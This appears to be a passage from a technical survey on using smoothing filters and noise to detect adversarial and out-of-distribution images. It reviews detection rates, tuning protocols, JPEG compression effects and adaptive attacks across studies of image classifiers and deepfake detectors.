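Enlarging the box from 3×3 to 9×9 raised the detection rate from 74% to 93% but lowered precision from 88% to 66%. Going from 5×5 to 9×9 added less than 2 points to the detection rate and more than doubled the false alarms.

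The filter's shape mattered as well as its size. The 5×5 cross and the 3×3 box both average nine pixels, but the cross detected 10 percentage points more of the attacks, with fewer false alarms. A grid search that varies only the width of a square window would not test shapes like the cross.

The 7×7 cross had the highest F1 on the training images (88.0%), followed by the 5×5 cross (87.8%). On the validation images, the 5×5 cross was highest (85.2%) and the 7×7 cross was third (84.2%). These differences are too small to establish which mask is better.

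The final filter for high-entropy images limits how much smoothing can change each pixel. It computes the pixel's rounded value and its value after smoothing the rounded image, then keeps whichever is closer to the pixel as received. If a pixel of 100 rounds to 107, the filter outputs 107 when smoothing gives 140, but 103 when smoothing gives 103. The idea is that an inconspicuous attack changes pixels only slightly, so a large correction is more likely to remove part of the picture.

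With this rule in place, Liang and colleagues retested the five best masks and chose the 7×7 cross. The complete detector scored an F1 of 94.7% on the training part and 95.5% on the validation part. These scores showed no sign of overfitting, but both parts used the same attack at the same epsilon.

### The tuned detector on new strengths and attacks

The test part added other values of epsilon and two attacks not used in tuning. The table leaves out attacks by an informed attacker. A range in the table means that Liang and colleagues ran CW at several levels of required confidence.

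| Attack | Images | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, epsilon 0.1 | MNIST | 91.1% | 94.5% |
| FGSM, 0.2 (used in tuning) | MNIST | 95.9% | 98.7% |
| FGSM, 0.3 | MNIST | 95.7% | 99.2% |
| FGSM, 0.4 | MNIST | 93.7% | 99.2% |
| CW, L2 | MNIST | 96.4–98.9% | 99.1% |
| CW, L-infinity | MNIST | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| FGSM, 1/255 (used in tuning) | ImageNet | 89.6% | 90.5% |
| FGSM, 2/255 | ImageNet | 78.9% | 90.6% |
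| DeepFool, two networks | ImageNet | 94.5% and 96.9% | 93.2% and 95.0% |
| CW, L2 | ImageNet | 100% | 92.5–98.0% |
| CW, L-infinity | ImageNet | 100% | 97.4% |

On photographs, doubling the size of the tuning attack lowered the detection rate from 89.6% to 78.9%, which doubled the share of missed attacks. Switching to DeepFool or CW raised the detection rate. This makes sense because both attacks search for the smallest change that works, so a filter strong enough for FGSM at 1/255 is more than strong enough for them. The results support tuning on a fairly large attack and expecting the filter to handle smaller ones, but they give no reason to expect a filter tuned on a small attack to handle larger ones.

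The perfect scores for CW on photographs come from runs of 75 to 100 attacked images. A detector with a true detection rate of about 97% could also catch 100 out of 100. Liang and colleagues did not tune or test against L0 attacks, because they considered the large changes these attacks make too hard to remove without damaging the picture.

Their overall detection rate is 95.0%, with a false positive rate of 2.1%. About 80% of the attacked images were digits, which the entropy rule is meant to round without smoothing. Counted separately, digits have a detection rate of 96.1% and a false positive rate of 1.0%, while photographs have rates of 90.7% and 6.9%. The photograph figures are the ones to use when judging a smoothing filter.

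### Estimating a Wiener filter from attacked images

The attacks used to tune a frequency-domain Wiener filter determine its whole shape, not just its strength. Kapoor and colleagues computed the gain S/(S + N) at every frequency for each of their 2,975 attacked training images, then averaged the gains across images.

One filter was made from a single attack, mFGSM, an iterated FGSM in which each step keeps some of the previous step's direction. A second filter averaged the gains for six attacks, including mFGSM. Both were tested on 500 other images by having the network label the filtered image, so the results apply to replacing an image with its filtered version, not to detecting adversarial images.

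The measure was mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the number of pixels that both the network and the correct answer assign to the class is divided by the number that either assigns to it. The mIoU is the average of these ratios over the classes. On clean images, ICNet scored 67.3% and the other network, FCN, scored 48.5%, and Wiener filtering lowered the scores by about half a point. The table shows the average improvement on attacked images.

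| Filter | ICNet | FCN |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener, from six attacks | +6 points | +3 points |
| Wiener, from mFGSM only | +8 points | +3.4 points |
| Non-local means | +5.8 points | +0.6 points |

The mFGSM filter did better than the combined one, although five of the six test attacks were not used to tune it. This is good evidence of transfer between attacks, but only between attacks on the same network.

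The combined filter reduced the mean squared error between attacked images and their clean originals by 20 points, compared with 13 for the mFGSM filter, but it improved the labels less. Choosing between the two filters by squared error would therefore have selected the worse one for labels.

Kapoor and colleagues built their filters from L-infinity attacks, and the filters still outperformed the other methods on an L2 version of mFGSM. They also state that the filters cope with a mismatch in attack strength, but the main text gives no separate figures for this. The gain formula suggests that a filter tuned on a weaker attack would remove too little of a stronger one. Where the image has four times the power of the tuning perturbation, the filter passes 80% of the input at that frequency. Doubling the perturbation quadruples its power, so the best gain would then be 50%.

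### Searching for a sequence of processing steps

Gupta, Akhtar and Dasgupta (2020), in *Determining Sequence of Image Processing Technique (IPT) to Detect Adversarial Attacks*, automated the choice with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts from random sequences of steps such as smoothing, sharpening, adding noise and thinning lines. It then repeatedly scores the sequences, keeps the best, recombines their parts and makes occasional random changes. Their detector measures how much the processing changes the pixels and checks, without using the classifier, whether the result looks more like that of a clean or an attacked image.

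For each attack, they ran the search on 75% of the attacked images and tested the winning sequence on the remaining 25%. On MNIST, the F1 scores for PGD, JSMA, CW and DeepFool were between 0.92 and 0.99. Sequences found with FGSM did much worse on some of the other attacks:

| Tested on | MNIST F1 | CIFAR-10 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| PGD | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| JSMA | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| DeepFool | 0.41 | 0.32 |
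| CW | 0.36 | 0.28 |

A detector that flags every image has an F1 of 0.67 on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The FGSM sequences scored lower than this on CW and DeepFool.

Liang and colleagues also tuned their detector on FGSM, but it transferred well to CW and DeepFool. This is probably because it looks for a change of label after filtering, and the smallest perturbations tend to be the easiest to undo. Detectors based on pixel statistics depend instead on the texture that a particular attack leaves, and CW and DeepFool leave very little.

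When a search covers this many sequences, some will also separate a small set of images by luck. Four kinds of step can form 87,380 sequences of up to eight steps, and there were as few as 250 images per attack. Gupta and colleagues report 80% accuracy with one sequence and 98% with six used together, but with six the F1 score dropped to 90% because false alarms increased.

### What each way of tuning can show

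Clean images are enough to set a threshold but not to choose the filter's strength, because a filter that leaves every image unchanged would never raise a false alarm. Choosing the strength requires some abnormal images, so the results on those images are no longer an independent test.

The same applies to a threshold set using attacked images. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) chooses a threshold that all the clean samples fall below and that still gives good results on the adversarial data. The detection rate on that adversarial data is therefore partly a result of how the threshold was chosen.

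Testing a detector on new images with the same attack used for tuning shows whether it has merely memorised the tuning images. *NeuroTrace* (2026) distinguishes this test from two others. One tunes the detector on a mixture of attacks and tests it on each, which shows whether a single detector can handle them all, but not whether it can handle an unfamiliar attack. The other tests unfamiliar attacks by tuning on attacks that have full access to the classifier and testing on attacks that don't, then doing the reverse. *FeatureLens* (2025) also tunes and tests on different attacks, in 16 combinations.

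Held-out attacks are informative only if they differ enough from the tuning attack. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a detector trained on FGSM had an average F1 of 99% on BIM, PGD and other gradient-based attacks, but 84% on TIPIM, which differs more from FGSM. BIM and PGD repeat FGSM steps, so detecting them is weak evidence that a detector will also catch CW or JSMA.

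Feature squeezing seems to transfer to new attacks better than many trained detectors, perhaps because it has few settings to fit to one attack. *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (2024) fitted several detectors with FGSM on CIFAR-10 and tested them on five other attacks. Feature squeezing averaged an AUROC of 0.91, while three detectors based on the network's internal features averaged between 0.54 and 0.79. Its lowest AUROC was 0.85, on the Square attack, which changes whole blocks of pixels that a small filter would leave mostly intact.

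#### Picking the winner on the reported attacks

Xu and colleagues set their thresholds without attacked images, but they used attacked images to choose their filters. They tried several combinations of filters on each dataset and reported the one with the best detection rate across all the attacks. Because they chose each combination on the same attacks they used to measure it, the published rates make it look better than it is.

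One is luck. If a designer compares 40 settings that each have a true detection rate of 84%, testing each on a separate set of 540 attacked images (roughly the number in the CIFAR-10 test), the best one would appear to catch about 87% by chance. The bias is smaller when all the settings are tested on the same images, as they were here, because they tend to miss the same ones. Even so, the winning CIFAR-10 combination beat the 2×2 median alone by only 0.9 points (84.5% against 83.6%), and picking the best of many settings could easily explain that gap. On ImageNet the advantage was 4.3 points, so at least part of it is probably real.

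The choice of filters can also overfit to the list of attacks. A combination chosen for eleven known attacks may have been selected because of its results on only one or two of them, and a larger test with the same eleven attacks would not reveal this. Kapoor and colleagues' strongest defence, a Wiener filter followed by non-local means, has the same weakness, since they found it by trying combinations and reporting the best.

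#### Counting alarms instead of rates

The measure used for tuning can also mislead. Kim and colleagues added a rule to their deepfake detector and chose its cutoff by subtracting the number of extra false alarms from the number of extra correct ones. The chosen cutoff added 825 correct alarms and 392 false ones. But the calibration set contained 5,000 fakes and only 2,000 real images, so the rule caught another 16.5% of the fakes while flagging another 19.6% of the real images. Comparing these rates would have exposed the problem before the competition, where the detector labelled only 43% to 57% of the real images correctly.

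### Recompressed images and file formats

Websites and phones often recompress ordinary images before they reach a classifier, and a detector tuned on pristine files may flag them as attacked. Kim and colleagues also built an adversarial-image detector that compares outputs before and after cropping. It flagged under 0.5% of unattacked synthetic faces in the first test, but its false positive rate on the competition images was 6.7% at an estimated JPEG quality of 90 or more, 23% at 70 to 80 and 87% below 50. Filtering did not avoid the problem, because the signal from their 3×3 median filter fell sharply at a JPEG quality of 70.

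Differences in file format can distort a comparison even when it isn't meant to test compression. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) examined a benchmark with real photographs in JPEG format and generated images in PNG. One detector appeared to improve under heavy compression, partly because the compression at first affected the two groups differently. Re-encoding every image at quality 95 halved the apparent improvement. Comparing clean JPEG photographs with attacked copies saved as PNG creates the same problem.

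### A tuning protocol

This protocol combines the sounder practices above. None of these studies followed all of it.

1. **Fix the candidate grid before looking at any results.** A reasonable start is a Gaussian with σ of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.5, a median with windows of 2×2, 3×3 and 5×5, and a local Wiener filter with 3×3 and 5×5 windows and noise variances of 1, 4 and 16 on the 0–255 scale. That makes 13 settings. Any combinations of filters belong on the list too.

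2. **Divide the clean images into a calibration set and a final test set.** All versions of a photograph, including attacked and recompressed ones, must stay on the same side of the split. Separating whole classes or sources, as Liang and colleagues did, makes the test harder and more realistic.

3. **Choose tuning attacks that leave different kinds of change.** PGD and JSMA cover small changes everywhere and large changes to a few pixels. Run PGD at two or more values of epsilon, including the largest that the detector is supposed to handle. Count only images that still fool the classifier after being saved. A detector meant for OOD images needs a separate validation set for them.

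4. **Compare the settings at one false positive rate.** For each setting, take the threshold from the clean calibration images, then measure the detection rate for each tuning attack. Choosing the setting with the best result on its worst attack prevents an easy attack from hiding a failure. With 500 attacked images, a detection rate near 85% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so settings closer than that are practically tied. Among these, the weakest filter is the sensible choice.

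5. **Freeze the filter, score and threshold.**

6. **Prepare attacks and strengths that the tuning did not use.** CW, DeepFool and Square would complement the tuning attacks above. FGSM and BIM would add little after PGD. Include values of epsilon between and above those used in tuning, to find where detection starts to fail.

7. **Prepare recompressed copies of the clean and attacked test images.** Use the same format and the same JPEG qualities for both, such as 90, 70 and 50. Report the false positive rate at each quality, and check how many attacks still work after compression.

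8. **Run the final test once.** Report the result for every attack, strength and compression level, along with the number of settings tried. If the results lead to a change in the detector, these images have become validation images, and the revised detector needs a new test set.

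## How well filtering exposes adversarial images

Smoothing filters expose most adversarial images whose changes are barely large enough to fool the classifier, but miss many whose changes are much larger. Detection also varies greatly between networks, and JPEG compression weakens it. Unless the text says otherwise, the attackers in these tests did not know about the filter.

### Detection rates by attack

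Xu and colleagues reported detection rates for each attack in 2018. For each attack they altered 100 images that the classifier had labelled correctly, then used half of the set to choose the threshold and half to measure detection, so each rate below is based on about 50 images. They counted eleven attacks because they ran JSMA and each version of CW twice, with two different target classes.

Their combined detectors caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, at false positive rates of 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3%. The AUROCs were 0.99, 0.96 and 0.94. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between attacks. In the table, a range covers the two target classes, and a dash marks an attack the team did not test on that dataset.

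| Attack | MNIST, 2×2 median | CIFAR-10, 2×2 median | CIFAR-10, combined | ImageNet, 2×2 median | ImageNet, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 73% | 19% | 21% | 36% | 43% |
| BIM | 28% | 55% | 55% | 42% | 64% |
| DeepFool | – | 72% | 77% | 71% | 79% |
| CW, L-infinity | 100% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 96–100% | 98–100% |
| CW, L2 | 94–100% | 98–100% | 100% | 89–100% | 91–100% |
| CW, L0 | 82–94% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 98–100% |
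| JSMA | 94–100% | 84–88% | 84–88% | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, the 2×2 median caught nearly every CW L0 image but only 55% of BIM images and 19% of FGSM images. Adding rounding and non-local means barely helped against FGSM. The overall rates look high partly because versions of CW make up six of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six of the nine on ImageNet. Against an even mix of FGSM and BIM, the combined detectors would have caught about 38% on CIFAR-10 and 54% on ImageNet.

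The individual rates are rough. The CIFAR-10 rate for FGSM, 19%, appears to come from 9 images caught out of 48, which is consistent with a true rate of about 10% to 32%. Sampling error of that size cannot explain the gap between 19% and 98%.

The 98% detection rate on MNIST is weak evidence for smoothing, because the combined detector there also rounded every pixel to black or white. Rounding alone caught all the FGSM images and 98% of the BIM images, while a 3×3 median filter alone caught 38% and 11%. Smoothing mattered mainly against the L0 version of CW, where rounding alone caught only 56%.

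All these rates exclude attacks that failed to fool the classifier. The combined detectors flagged 20% to 25% of those, several times the rate for clean images, so failed attacks can give some early warning.

A trained filter detected more attacks than a fixed one on MNIST but fewer on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues also ran MagNet, Meng and Chen's detector, which uses a trained neural network in place of the fixed filter, and compared it with feature squeezing at matched false positive rates. On MNIST, MagNet caught 95.6% of successful attacks and feature squeezing caught 78.8%. On CIFAR-10, MagNet caught 50.5% and feature squeezing caught 61.9%.

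### Why larger changes survive the filter

Xu and colleagues were surprised that FGSM and BIM, two of the oldest attacks, were the hardest to detect. They suspected perturbation size was the reason, since CW searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier and FGSM and BIM do not.

A made-up example with two classes shows how this could happen. Suppose the correct class leads by 4 logits on the clean image, and the filter removes 70% of any perturbation's effect on that gap.

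| | Modest attack | Large attack |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the gap caused by the attack | 7 | 24 |
| Lead of the wrong class before filtering | 3 | 20 |
| Shift that remains after filtering | 2.1 | 7.2 |
| Class in the lead after filtering | Correct, by 1.9 | Wrong, by 3.2 |
| L1 score | 1.64 | 0.08 |

The filter removes the same share of both perturbations, but only the modest attack crosses back over the class boundary. Filtering changes the large attack's logit gap by 16.8, compared with 4.9 for the modest attack, yet the large attack keeps its label with 96% confidence and its detection score is almost zero. A detector that measured logits would detect the large attack more easily.

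Low confidence is a second possible cause and works in the opposite direction. Xu and colleagues note that FGSM often produces low-confidence errors, which cannot reach a high L1 score even when the filter restores the correct answer. The published rates do not separate the two causes.

### Adding noise instead of smoothing

Some detectors disturb the image with random noise instead of a filter, and their results help separate the effect of the disturbance from that of the score. Roth and colleagues' log-odds test adds noise and measures how much the gap between two classes' logits changes. On images attacked with PGD, they report detection rates of 94% to 99% for three CIFAR-10 networks and above 99% for five ImageNet networks, with false positive rates between 0.2% and 1.9%.

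For comparison, Roth and colleagues quote detection rates for feature squeezing of 55% on CIFAR-10 and 64% on ImageNet. These match the BIM rates in the table above, which come from different networks and attack settings. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing detected 100% of attacks by the L2 version of CW, while the log-odds test detected 91.6% at a similar false positive rate. Roth and colleagues say that calibrating their test on L2 attacks would probably improve its result.

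Their detection rate rose as the attack grew stronger, as expected from the logit figures in the example above. So the large attacks that feature squeezing misses can be detected by other methods. But the comparison doesn't show that noise works better than smoothing, because the two detectors use different scores as well as different ways of disturbing the image. A fair test would compare noise with a median filter using the same score and the same network.

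The log-odds test later fared badly against attackers who knew about it. When Roth and colleagues tried one such attack, the test still detected 71% to 81% of the images, at false positive rates of 2.8% to 4.5%. But *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) reported a way to bypass the test that same year. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes further work in which attackers with full access to the classifier exposed flaws in the test. That work attributed the flaws to the common misconception that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all of them.

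#### Noise on medical scans

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* applies a similar idea to radiology. The detector adds Gaussian noise to a scan eight times, takes the median change in the network's output, and flags the scan if this exceeds two standard deviations of the changes on clean scans. Across three networks, four attacks and three kinds of image (chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs), the mean detection rate was 94.8% at a false positive rate of 3.0%. The lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for FGSM on retinal photographs.

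Several choices made these attacks easier to catch. The iterative attacks stopped as soon as the label changed, which left the images just past the class boundary, where a small disturbance is most likely to push them back. Each network had only two classes, so any change from the wrong label restored the right one. The test also excluded failed attacks and scans that the network had mislabelled before any attack.

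With failed attacks included, one network's detection rate on chest X-rays was 86.1%, again at 3.0% false positives. Some of that drop is harmless, because a failed attack does no damage. The paper reports a rate of 98.0% when it keeps only scans for which the network's original output was close to the correct answer. An operator cannot make that selection, because it requires the true diagnosis and the scan from before the attack.

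The paper also claims that nobody can craft an attack adapted to this detector, but does not test any such attack. The history of the log-odds test, which also relies on noise, is a good reason to doubt the claim.

### Median against Wiener

Gao compared the median and Wiener filters using MobileNet and the FGSM and BIM images that Xu and colleagues had made from ImageNet photographs. A small trained classifier used the top-five score to label each image as adversarial or not. The main test included images from both attacks, while each of the others included only one attack.

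| Test | FGSM, median | FGSM, Wiener | BIM, median | BIM, Wiener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks mixed | 60% | 66% | 54% | 68% |
| One attack, nearest neighbour | 56% | 36% | 40% | 56% |
| One attack, decision tree | 68% | 50% | 42% | 58% |
| One attack, random forest | 62% | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| One attack, support-vector machine | – | 66% | – | 74% |

Gao concludes from the mixed test that the Wiener filter is better than the median filter, but the single-attack results are less clear. When both filters used the same classifier, the median filter did better on FGSM in all three comparisons, while the Wiener filter did better on BIM in all three. The Wiener filter's best results came with a support-vector machine, but there is no median result for that classifier. In the mixed test, Gao used whichever classifier had done best in training, so it may have differed between the two filters.

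The samples are also small. Each attack had 100 images, and half went to training, so the lead of 66% to 60% on FGSM amounts to three images and the 14-point lead on BIM to seven. If the two tests were independent, the standard error of each difference would be about 10 percentage points, so even the BIM result is inconclusive.

A more serious problem is that Gao reports no false positive rate. The Wiener filter's overall detection rate was about 67%, but a detector that flagged two-thirds of all images at random would catch about as many attacks. Without the share of clean images flagged, it is impossible to tell how much better than chance the filter was. Its apparent lead over feature squeezing means little for the same reason, since feature squeezing reached its rates while flagging 8.3% of clean images.

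Gao converted the images to greyscale only for the Wiener filter and gave that filter a constant noise-to-signal ratio, so it is unclear how much of the filter's result came from smoothing. The study justifies including a properly configured Wiener filter among the candidates, but not choosing it over a median filter.

### One filter on six deepfake detectors

A filter can work well on one network and fail on a closely related one. In July 2026, Kim and colleagues applied a 3×3 median filter to six networks that classify pictures of faces as real or fake. All six started from the same pretrained network, CLIP ViT-L/14, and differed mainly in how further training had adapted it. They scored each image by the absolute change in its logit after filtering.

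The adversarial images came from four sources. One was the set of 1,002 faces that the team had generated and attacked for a competition. The other three were attacked versions of AI-generated faces, face swaps, and reenactments, which transfer one person's expressions to another's face. The ranges below cover all four sources.

| Network | What further training changed | AUROC, uncompressed | AUROC after JPEG at quality 80 |
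|---|---|---|---|
| EFFORT | A residual part of the weights, after a matrix decomposition | 0.81–0.98 | 0.58–0.79 |
| Linear probe | A new final layer only | 0.77–0.91 | 0.56–0.71 |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | 0.61–0.78 | 0.44–0.69 |
| GenD-CLIP | The normalisation layers only | 0.65–0.66 | 0.60–0.65 |
| LoRA | Small added matrices, about 1% of the weights | 0.53–0.66 | 0.44–0.56 |
| ForAda | Added adapter modules | 0.41–0.66 | 0.44–0.65 |

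Only EFFORT stayed above 0.8 on every source. The linear probe came second, while LoRA and ForAda were close to chance on some sources. EFFORT scored 0.98 on the competition images, which the team had optimised to fool twelve detectors, including EFFORT. On the other three sources it scored between 0.81 and 0.89, and Kim and colleagues expect results against unfamiliar attackers to be closer to this range.

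Attacking a network directly did not guarantee a strong detection signal in it. ForAda's AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.66 on the last three sources, even though some of the attacks there targeted ForAda itself.

Kim and colleagues expected the signal to be strongest in the networks that training changed least. The linear probe did better than full fine-tuning, but LoRA, which changes about 1% of the weights, did worse than both. EFFORT is also one of the more heavily modified networks. They offer a conjecture about EFFORT's training method but did not test it. Until someone explains the difference, a designer has to measure the signal on the network the detector will protect.

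The average shift can overstate how well filtering separates adversarial images from real ones. In the study's pilot, with 100 images per category, the linear probe's average shift was 31 logits on adversarial images and 0.85 on real ones. Yet its AUROC in the larger test was at most 0.91. A few very large shifts can produce a high average even if many adversarial images hardly move, whereas AUROC depends on how the individual images rank.

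### JPEG compression hides attacks and imitates them

Compressing the attacked images lowered the AUROC for nearly every network and source in the table. For EFFORT on face swaps, it fell from 0.89 to 0.68 at quality 80. When Kim and colleagues varied the compression quality, the AUROC on face swaps was 0.85 at quality 95, 0.69 at quality 80 and 0.47 at quality 70, which is no better than chance. At quality 70 and below, none of the filters or combinations they tried recovered a usable signal.

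The likely reason is that JPEG compression already discards much of the fine detail that a small median filter would remove, so filtering changes the image less. Some of the lost detections may be harmless, because compression can also break the attack. The attack was less likely to break in the competition images, which the team had designed to survive JPEG compression at quality 80.

Compression also causes false alarms, because a compressed clean image can respond to filtering much as an attacked one does. In an earlier pilot, the team tested the 3×3 median filter with a network that combines two general-purpose image models, SigLIP and DINOv2. The test separated images attacked to fool ForAda from unattacked synthetic faces well, with an AUROC of 0.87. Against real photographs compressed at quality 80, the AUROC was 0.23, meaning the compressed photographs usually scored higher than the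 attacked images.

#### Combining filters to separate the two

Different filters respond differently to compression and to attacks, so combining them may help tell the two apart. Kim and colleagues measured how far a 5×5 median filter, rounding to 4 bits and a Gaussian filter with σ = 1 each moved the features in one internal layer of GenD-DINOv3, a deepfake detector. They then fitted a logistic regression to these three measurements and the change in the final logit. It separated adversarial images from compressed ones with an AUROC of 0.998, and from all the non-adversarial images together with an AUROC of 0.93.

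Those figures come from about 100 images per category and may not hold on a larger set. In the same study, a different detector, based on distances between internal features, scored a perfect 1.000 in a pilot of that size. On the full set of 24,404 competition images, it caught none of the team's own 1,002 attacked images, because feature distances were much larger there than in the pilot.

The broader test of combined filters produced smaller gains. On EFFORT, Kim and colleagues combined the logit shifts from two median filters, a Gaussian filter and 4-bit rounding.

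| Source of attacked images | Uncompressed, 3×3 median | Uncompressed, combined | JPEG 80, 3×3 median | JPEG 80, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition images | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| AI-generated faces | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Face swaps | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Reenactments | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

On uncompressed images, the regression gave the 3×3 median the most weight. After JPEG compression, that weight fell almost to zero and the 5×5 median received the most, which is consistent with compression having already removed what the smaller window detects. A detector for images from websites or phones should therefore include a larger window among its candidate filters, even if a 3×3 median does better on uncompressed images.

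### Filters inside newer detectors

Several detectors from 2026 use blur as one of many disturbances. Two of them protect vision-language models, which relate images to text and can write captions, for example. These models have no fixed list of classes, so the two detectors compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model converts images into.

*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) makes ten altered copies of each image using large crops, masked pixels, Gaussian blur and JPEG compression. If the copies' embeddings are on average similar enough to the original's, the model answers as usual. The paper sets the similarity threshold on clean images for a false positive rate of 5%.

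An image that fails this check goes to a slower stage instead of being rejected. The model describes every copy, and a separate language model merges the descriptions into one answer only if they disagree. A false alarm therefore takes extra computing time but doesn't lose the image, which makes a 5% false-alarm rate easier to accept than in a system that refuses flagged images. The design averages over all ten copies, so if only the blurred ones reveal an attack, the others weaken the signal.

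Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, compare each image with a fixed set of general text prompts. They measure how much the image's similarities to the prompts change after weak alterations to the image, and combine this with several other measurements in a small trained classifier. They report strong detection of attacks the classifier was trained on, and weaker but still substantial detection of unfamiliar attacks. These results support instability as one useful signal among several, but do not give a detection rate for smoothing alone.

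*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) tested attacks that a small filter is unlikely to remove. Its detector for ordinary classifiers makes ten randomly altered copies of an image, with changes that can include motion blur and JPEG compression, and measures how much the labels and features vary. The detector also uses the output of a second network trained to recognise five types of attack. On 64×64 images, the AUROC was 0.96 for FGSM, 0.94 for PGD, 0.91 for patches (which alter one small region heavily) and 0.88 for geometric distortions such as rotation. The figures for patches and distortions are not evidence that blur detects them, because the second network was trained on examples of both.

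### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows about the detector must fool both it and the classifier, but earlier detectors rarely stopped such attackers. Roth and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods in 2017 and considered all but one completely broken. The remaining method, which relies on dropout, still failed against 98% of their attacks on CIFAR-10.

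Xu and colleagues tested their MNIST detector, which combines a 2×2 median filter with rounding to black and white, against an informed attack that He and colleagues devised. The table shows the share of attempts that fooled both the classifier and the detector.

| Condition | Any wrong label | Next class as target | Least likely class as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on the changes | 68% | 44% | 24% |
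| Changes limited to an epsilon of 0.3 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| No limit, randomised rounding | 17.0% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| No limit, randomised rounding, attacker prepared for it | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

Liang and colleagues ran a comparable test on 1,000 digits, and the informed attacker succeeded on 67% of them.

Xu and colleagues reply that the 68% exaggerates the danger, because an attacker who may change pixels without limit can always force an error. In the successful images, the largest change to any pixel averaged 79% to 89% of the full range, and many of the digits looked obviously wrong. Their argument is reasonable if a person will see the image, but weak for an automated system that nobody monitors.

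The 1% is probably too low an estimate of what a limited attacker could do. Xu and colleagues appear to have clipped the changes found by the unlimited attack to fit the limit. An attacker who searched within the limit from the start might do better.

Their other reply is to randomise the detector so that an attacker cannot know the exact filter. Randomly varying the cutoff between black and white lowered the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for several possible cutoffs raised it to 46.5%, although the images became still more distorted. When the target was the least likely class, this prepared attacker did slightly better against the randomised detector than the original attacker did against the fixed one. Xu and colleagues also suggest applying the median filter to randomly chosen regions, but their experiment randomised only the cutoff.

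#### What digits cannot settle

Neither MNIST result shows the effect of smoothing alone. The detector by Xu and colleagues also rounded every pixel, and the one by Liang and colleagues normally rounds digits without smoothing them. Rounding removes even large changes to the nearly black or nearly white pixels of a digit, so an attacker has to make very visible changes. Photographs lack this protection. Almost all of the attacks by Roth and colleagues on an undefended ImageNet network succeeded with an epsilon of 2/255, which leaves an informed attacker much more room to increase the changes before a person would notice them.

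The alarm thresholds differ just as much. The detector raises an alarm when filtering moves more than about 0.15% of the probability between classes on MNIST digits, but only above about 61% on ImageNet photographs. An attacker who knows about the detector should therefore find it much easier to avoid an alarm on photographs, and attack success rates measured on digits may greatly understate the risk.

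The evidence from colour images is mixed. He et al. reported 100% success against an earlier version of feature squeezing on MNIST and, according to Xu et al., found similar results on CIFAR-10 with rounding and median smoothing. Xu et al. attribute their own lower figure on MNIST to a different network and a much lower threshold, but a threshold that low is not available on CIFAR-10.

*Dithering Defense* (2026) reports a more favourable result, but it classifies the filtered image in place of the original rather than using the filter for detection. It reduces each image to a few brightness levels by dithering, which spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, and then applies a Gaussian blur. With three levels, the most damaging informed attack in the test lowered classification accuracy from 79.6% to 77.3%. Accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points with blur alone and by 9.6 with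 four-level dithering and no blur. The test measured whether the network still labelled the filtered image correctly. A comparison detector uses the original image's label whenever it raises no alarm, so these small losses do not measure how often an informed attacker would evade such a detector.

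## How well filtering exposes out-of-distribution images

Smoothing an attacked image may restore the classifier's original answer, but an OOD image has no adversarial perturbation to remove and no earlier, correct answer to restore. If a classifier knows only cats, dogs and horses, smoothing a photograph of a lizard blurs it slightly, but the lizard still belongs to none of the three classes.

Suppose the classifier gives the lizard image the probabilities (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), and filtering changes them to (0.34, 0.36, 0.30). The L1 score, which adds up the absolute changes, is 0.06 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.12. Xu and colleagues' thresholds for a 2×2 median filter were above 1.1 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so a detector using them would not flag this image. A detector that flags every change of label would, because the label changes from the first class to the second. But it would do so only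 because the top two probabilities are nearly tied, and it flags clean images near a tie for the same reason.

Low confidence also limits the score. If the classifier gave its top class a probability of 40% and filtering raised that to 100%, the score would reach only 1.2, and blurring is unlikely to make an unfamiliar object clearer. But a detector can flag an image for a top probability of 40% without any filter. A filter is worth using only if it catches OOD images that the classifier labels confidently.

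### When smoothing could still change the answer

Filtering can expose a confident error on an OOD image if the confidence depends on fine detail. Suppose a classifier labels a close-up of knitted fabric "chain-link fence" because of its mesh, with probabilities of (0.96, 0.03, 0.01). If a blur removes the mesh and changes the probabilities to (0.30, 0.45, 0.25), the score of 1.32 exceeds Xu and colleagues' ImageNet threshold of 1.2128, and the detector flags the image. If the classifier labels a doughnut "bagel" because of its ring shape, the same blur changes the probabilities very little.

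Filtering is better suited to detecting photographs from cameras noisier than those used for the training data, because a filter can remove sensor noise and the model's answer may then change. AI image generators can also leave fine, regular traces that photographs lack.

Clean images also depend on fine detail, so the score separates the two groups only if OOD images depend on it more. Some OOD images, such as out-of-focus photographs, depend on it less. If the defocus is equivalent to a Gaussian blur with σ = 2, and the detector applies a further blur with σ = 1, then at 0.25 cycles per pixel the detector's filter removes 71% of a wave's amplitude in a sharp photograph. In the out-of-focus photograph, the defocus has already removed more than 99% of it. Blurred images will therefore tend to score lower than clean ones, and a detector that flags only large changes will miss them.

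### Blurred images as training material

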